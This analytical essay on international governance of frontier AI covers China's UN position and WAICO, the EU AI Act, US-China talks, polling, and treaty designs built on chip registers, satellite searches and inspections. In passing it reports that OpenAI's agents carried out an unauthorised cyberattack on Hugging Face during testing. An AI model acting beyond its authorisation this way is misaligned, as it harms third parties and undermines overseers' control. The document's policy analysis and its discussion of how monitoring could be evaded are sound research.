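China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for states to form a global framework with broad consensus soon and for humans always to make the final decision in military uses. He also said that every state has the right to choose its own AI technology, and warned that exclusive blocs that force others to take sides slow technical progress, harm smaller countries and leave the world with incompatible systems. China has its own interest in the matter, since American export controls limit its access to advanced chips and its companies want customers for their open models.

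China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that the number of founding countries had grown to 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement. WAICO is still being set up, and a Chinese spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building AI capacity in developing countries.

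WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty in form, so it is harder to claim that the Council of Europe has the only treaty on AI. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. A state can share those aims without changing what its developers do. Joining also doesn't seem to commit a country to China's side of an argument, since Kazakhstan and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call.

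China has not agreed to limit how powerful its models become or to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories and data centres. In September 2024 it declined to endorse even a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported in Seoul. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) cautiously describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which seems about right. Fu's condition of broad consensus would leave China free to reject any particular rule. As long as the United States refuses to negotiate, Chinese officials can support UN rules without saying which ones they would accept, so it is hard to tell how much their support means.

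### The EU's mix of domestic and international rules

The EU already has a binding AI law and would like other countries to bring their rules closer to it. Its AI Act requires developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

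This gives the EU leverage that most supporters of a treaty lack, because few developers want to lose European customers. But the Act doesn't cover military AI, and European regulators have little power over a foreign company that keeps a dangerous model in-house or sells it only elsewhere. The Commission's president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and the institution it proposes would help with such cases if it ever gained real verification powers.

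But European governments have been careful not to let international rules replace their own. They tied the Council of Europe convention to the AI Act, which left them free to revise the Act. In November 2025 the Commission had already proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A treaty with detailed duties and fixed dates would have made that delay harder. The EU supports binding rules in general, but it hasn't yet shown that it would accept international ones stricter than its own.

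Some campaigners would rather have more countries act as the EU has than wait for a treaty. One is Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he welcomed the speeches in New York and asked every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar non-compliant companies from its market. National parliaments could adopt all of these measures on their own, but a halt to the most dangerous research, which he also wants, would have little effect unless the countries that host it took part.

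### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping have nevertheless started to talk about AI. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Public accounts of the channel describe no legal duty to use it and no penalty for failing to report an incident.

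The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

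Nothing made public from either meeting amounts to a treaty. Even a written joint statement would bind the two countries only if they meant it to create legal obligations. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment, but it was also political, not legally binding. Bessent's version covers far more decisions and is less well documented.

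The incident channel may still be the part most likely to become law. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, which Soviet officials were slow to disclose, governments agreed within five months on a treaty that obliges states to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. It took effect a month later, and the Soviet Union, China and the United States all joined. A duty to report AI incidents wouldn't slow down either side's developers much, so the argument about the race is weaker here. Reporting is harder in AI, though, because a break-in by AI agents may leave no sign of who was responsible, whereas other countries can detect drifting radiation for themselves.

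### Companies: from inspectors to common tests

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Neither man is reported to have asked for a treaty, though ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) presents their remarks as a plea for the UN to control the technology. Governments could adopt common tests through a voluntary standard or national laws. An agreement on biological weapons would be closer to a treaty, since it would have to be between states.

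OpenAI's leaders had asked for more in May 2023. In *Governance of Superintelligence*, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. An authority with those powers would almost certainly need a treaty. The same month, Altman asked US senators for a national licensing agency. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

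Anthropic's requests have changed less. Its co-founder Jack Clark told the Security Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone and should develop reliable ways to test the systems. Amodei asked for much the same three years later, but added verification and a specific ban.

There are reasons to discount these statements somewhat. A company gains from rules that slow its competitors as much as itself, and it risks little by asking for international rules that the US government has already refused. Other companies have resisted even voluntary rules. Meta declined in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying it went beyond the AI Act. The warnings still weaken the common argument against regulation that only people who don't understand the technology worry about it. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made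 this point at the Council and said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

### What the public has been asked

Polls show wide support for regulating AI, but pollsters have mostly asked about rules in general. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question is a good one because respondents had to weigh rules against speed, but it concerned the US government and didn't mention that China might get ahead.

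The University of Melbourne and KPMG study *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) came closer to asking about a treaty. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 70 percent thought AI regulation was necessary. When asked what form it should take, about three quarters supported international laws and regulation. Respondents could support several forms at once and did not have to consider what their own country would give up, so the result shows goodwill towards international rules more than willingness to make sacrifices for them.

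That goodwill may not extend to the United States and China, whose consent matters most. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 25 countries, found that in the median country 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate the use of AI effectively and 53% trusted the EU, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. None of the three polls included a question about a treaty, and all took place before the July 2026 break-in.

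## What a treaty on frontier AI would contain and how it could be checked

People who want a treaty on frontier AI disagree about what it should forbid. Some would ban a short list of dangerous uses and behaviours. Others would let developers keep building stronger models as long as they test them and report accidents. A smaller group would ban building more powerful models altogether. A stricter treaty would require inspectors to see more, and some of the methods they would need don't exist yet.

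### What each design would forbid

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and wrote one of the more specific lists of "red lines". They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do these things.

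More than 200 politicians, scientists and other prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. The letter did not specify the limits, though *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article, lists autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI and AI in nuclear warfare among its suggestions. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but it left governments with the hardest part, deciding what the limits should be, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines in September 2026. Participants at the November summit in Barbados wanted frontier models kept under human control, but the closing statement, as Xinhua describes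 it, called for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity.

A ban on a behaviour, such as self-replication, is harder to obey than a ban on a use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. People can obey a ban on a use by not using AI that way, but to obey a ban on a behaviour, developers have to make sure a model won't do something even if someone asks it to. OpenAI's agents arguably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not told them to do.

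A framework convention, the option Singapore raised, would require less at first. Parties could promise to pass laws requiring developers to test models before release, give independent evaluators access and report serious incidents. Later protocols could set numerical limits. Other governments could easily see whether a party had passed such laws, but would find it harder to judge whether the tests were any good. Tests also protect people only if someone has the power to stop a model that fails. The July break-in happened during testing, so rules that apply only at release would not have prevented it.

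Proposals for a halt go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wrote the most detailed recent version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their full draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think could cause human extinction.

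The proposed limits depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. No one could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing one. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

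The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, well below the frontier, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. People could go on using those models but could not improve them much. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found outright bans starting at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, with Aguirre's at the top of that range. That is a thousandfold difference, but no one knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

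### Borrowed institutions

Advocates of all these designs cite existing organisations as models, most often the IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It uses inspectors, more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A treaty that limited frontier AI would need to give inspectors a similar right to enter buildings and monitor equipment.

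Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why arms control is hard to copy for AI. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous in a way that all experts would accept. Companies, rather than governments, also lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. The comparison works better if inspectors count chips instead of judging models, which is one reason proposals for a halt focus on hardware.

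The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research so that governments can argue from the same findings. The UN's scientific panel on AI already does something similar. But the IPCC's full assessments appear several years apart, which would be much too slow for AI. Climate scientists can also work largely from public data, while AI companies keep much of the important evidence to themselves. A duty to report incidents would give the UN panel some of that evidence.

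CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. Countries could likewise share an AI laboratory for safety research, or make it the only place allowed to build the most powerful models. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, but an AI laboratory that published its methods would help anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model elsewhere. A joint laboratory would also end the AI race only if its members closed their rival projects, and they would still need a body like the IAEA to check that they had.

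### Why inspectors would count chips

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might keep it busy 40% of the time. With 100,000 of them, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 16 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the smaller run, because they assume the chips use a faster, less precise number format and are busy half the time.

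Inspectors can limit the computing power available for a training run by limiting the number of chips. They can't limit how long a run lasts, but the speed of each type of chip is public, and chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Chips are also expensive physical objects that few factories can make. If no one can gather more than 16 unmonitored chips, a forbidden run is still possible but takes years. A weakness of the MIRI draft is that a hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10^24 operations in a month.

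A fixed limit on unmonitored chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years. To keep that model equally hard to train on unmonitored chips, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to less than one.

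Progress can also come in jumps. The same 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry that another such jump could come with little warning, which would be a serious problem for any threshold that takes years to renegotiate.

The MIRI draft addresses this in two ways. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, and the change could last up to thirty days without the council's approval. The treaty would also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient chips. A limit on compute alone would probably not hold for long, so a lasting halt would require limits on research too.

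### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start with a register of chip clusters. Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to list its clusters, including the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. It would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since China would not let it join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwanese nuclear sites.

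Older chips are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still have about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the 10^26 example requires. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

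No international register of AI chips exists, but most of the tools for keeping one do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre to confirm that exported chips are there. American export controls could serve as a trial for such methods before any treaty, though a video tour can only reveal that chips are missing, and recovering them would be up to someone else.

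Other countries would use satellites to look for sites that a government hasn't declared. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has much larger cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip site look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Satellites can therefore find the sites needed for a 10^26 run but would probably miss the 1,000 chips that could break MIRI's limit in a month.

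These results also assume that no one is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government did try, other countries couldn't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the possibility of hiding them under the sea, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model there. Supporters of a halt reply that a large secret project also needs staff, electricity and suppliers, any of which might reveal it. They add that the longer countries wait, the more chips there will be to find, which seems right.

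A suspicious government could request an inspection at short notice. The MIRI draft gives the host 24 hours to open the site and allows up to 20 such inspections per country each year. But the treaty's executive council must approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever requested one. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese intelligence services would carry on their own checks, which might matter more than the formal inspections.

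### Recording what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use, with 95% accuracy in tests where the operator cooperated. No one has systematically tested this software against an operator who disguises the work, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

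A counter inside each chip that recorded its operations would be more useful, because it would measure training compute directly. H100s already have such counters for debugging, but an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He finds that the methods a treaty most needs are generally the least mature, and worries that chip manufacturing will have spread to more companies and countries by the time these methods are ready.

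Equipment outside the chips might be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of each piece of data that passes, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspector would receive only the fingerprints, and the company would keep the data. Later the inspector would pick some fingerprints at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If a company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

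The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the building by cable. It wouldn't stop the computation itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk. The device is still only a design, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Until such tools work, inspectors would have to be on site all the time, and the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

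### Checking on researchers

Research leaves fewer traces than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes work that found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. That is under MIRI's 16-chip limit and, Scher concedes, too few to detect reliably.

So inspectors would have to rely on people. Scher lists 28 methods, including interviews, search warrants, auditors who work permanently inside AI companies, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Many of these are already used in other fields. A US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. No government has used these methods to enforce an international ban on AI research, and some, such as monitoring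 software on researchers' computers, would be very intrusive.

Inspectors could feasibly interview many of the people able to advance frontier AI, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Ideas that work in small experiments also often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to notice. But Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. These systems couldn't blow the whistle in the ordinary way, and anyone with their files could copy them. Inspectors would then also have to monitor how people use existing models, which the MIRI draft mostly tries to avoid.

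### Violations and withdrawal

Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, make the government give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council would need both the United States and China to agree, so it couldn't punish either country.

As a last resort, any party could act alone to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues present this as self-defence under the UN Charter. That argument is weak because the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and most governments reject the use of force against more distant threats. A treaty also can't strip non-members of the Charter's protection against attack. The threat of force might still deter a small country. But bombing data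 centres in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the realistic penalty if either breaks the treaty is that the other resumes the AI race.

If a developer refused tests, members of a framework convention could use milder penalties, such as closing their markets to it or cutting off its chip supply. These penalties deserve attention early in the talks because enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve treaties' results in Hoffman and colleagues' review.

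Withdrawal terms matter because a member could use the treaty to hold back its rivals and then leave when it is ready. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country that kept 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run 29 days after leaving. But the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that requires them to give up so much in order to leave.

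Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members give only four months' notice before withdrawing. Building a large data centre has taken as little as four months, and he argues that if a country outside the treaty starts building one, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. By his figures, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a leading country that had to wait a year could lose its advantage. But a short notice period also gives the remaining members less time to persuade the departing one to stay. Preventing outsiders from buying chips could reduce the need for a quick exit and allow a longer notice period.

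### Secrets, power and lost benefits

Companies would worry that inspectors might steal their methods. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft requires a developer to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, which would share information about the run with both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors couldn't take data away, and network fingerprints would reveal none of it, but inspectors could still remember the methods they saw. Military sites are a harder case, because the draft allows less physical access to them and a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it there.

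Smaller countries would have reason to worry that the United States and China could amend the MIRI treaty for every member without the others' consent. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a group of one to ten people might be the first to control a superintelligence. Stanciuc reported that Türk gave the Human Rights Council a similar warning about the present, saying that very few men control AI, with hardly any limits on their power. The reply is a decent argument for having some treaty, but it doesn't justify giving two governments so much control over this one. More council seats would be fairer, though every new member with a veto would make quick decisions harder.

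The biggest drawback of a halt would be losing the medical, scientific and economic benefits of better general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. The draft lets people keep using existing models and allows specialised systems, such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the remaining loss. They cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which means that most put it lower. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, or who expects developers to solve the safety problems as they go, would reasonably prefer a convention on testing.

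Finke suggests a compromise for people who are unsure, in which governments would limit AI for a fixed period and set up an organisation at the start to work out when development could safely resume. That would reduce the loss if the danger turned out to be small, but developers who expected the limits to end might spend the time preparing to race again.
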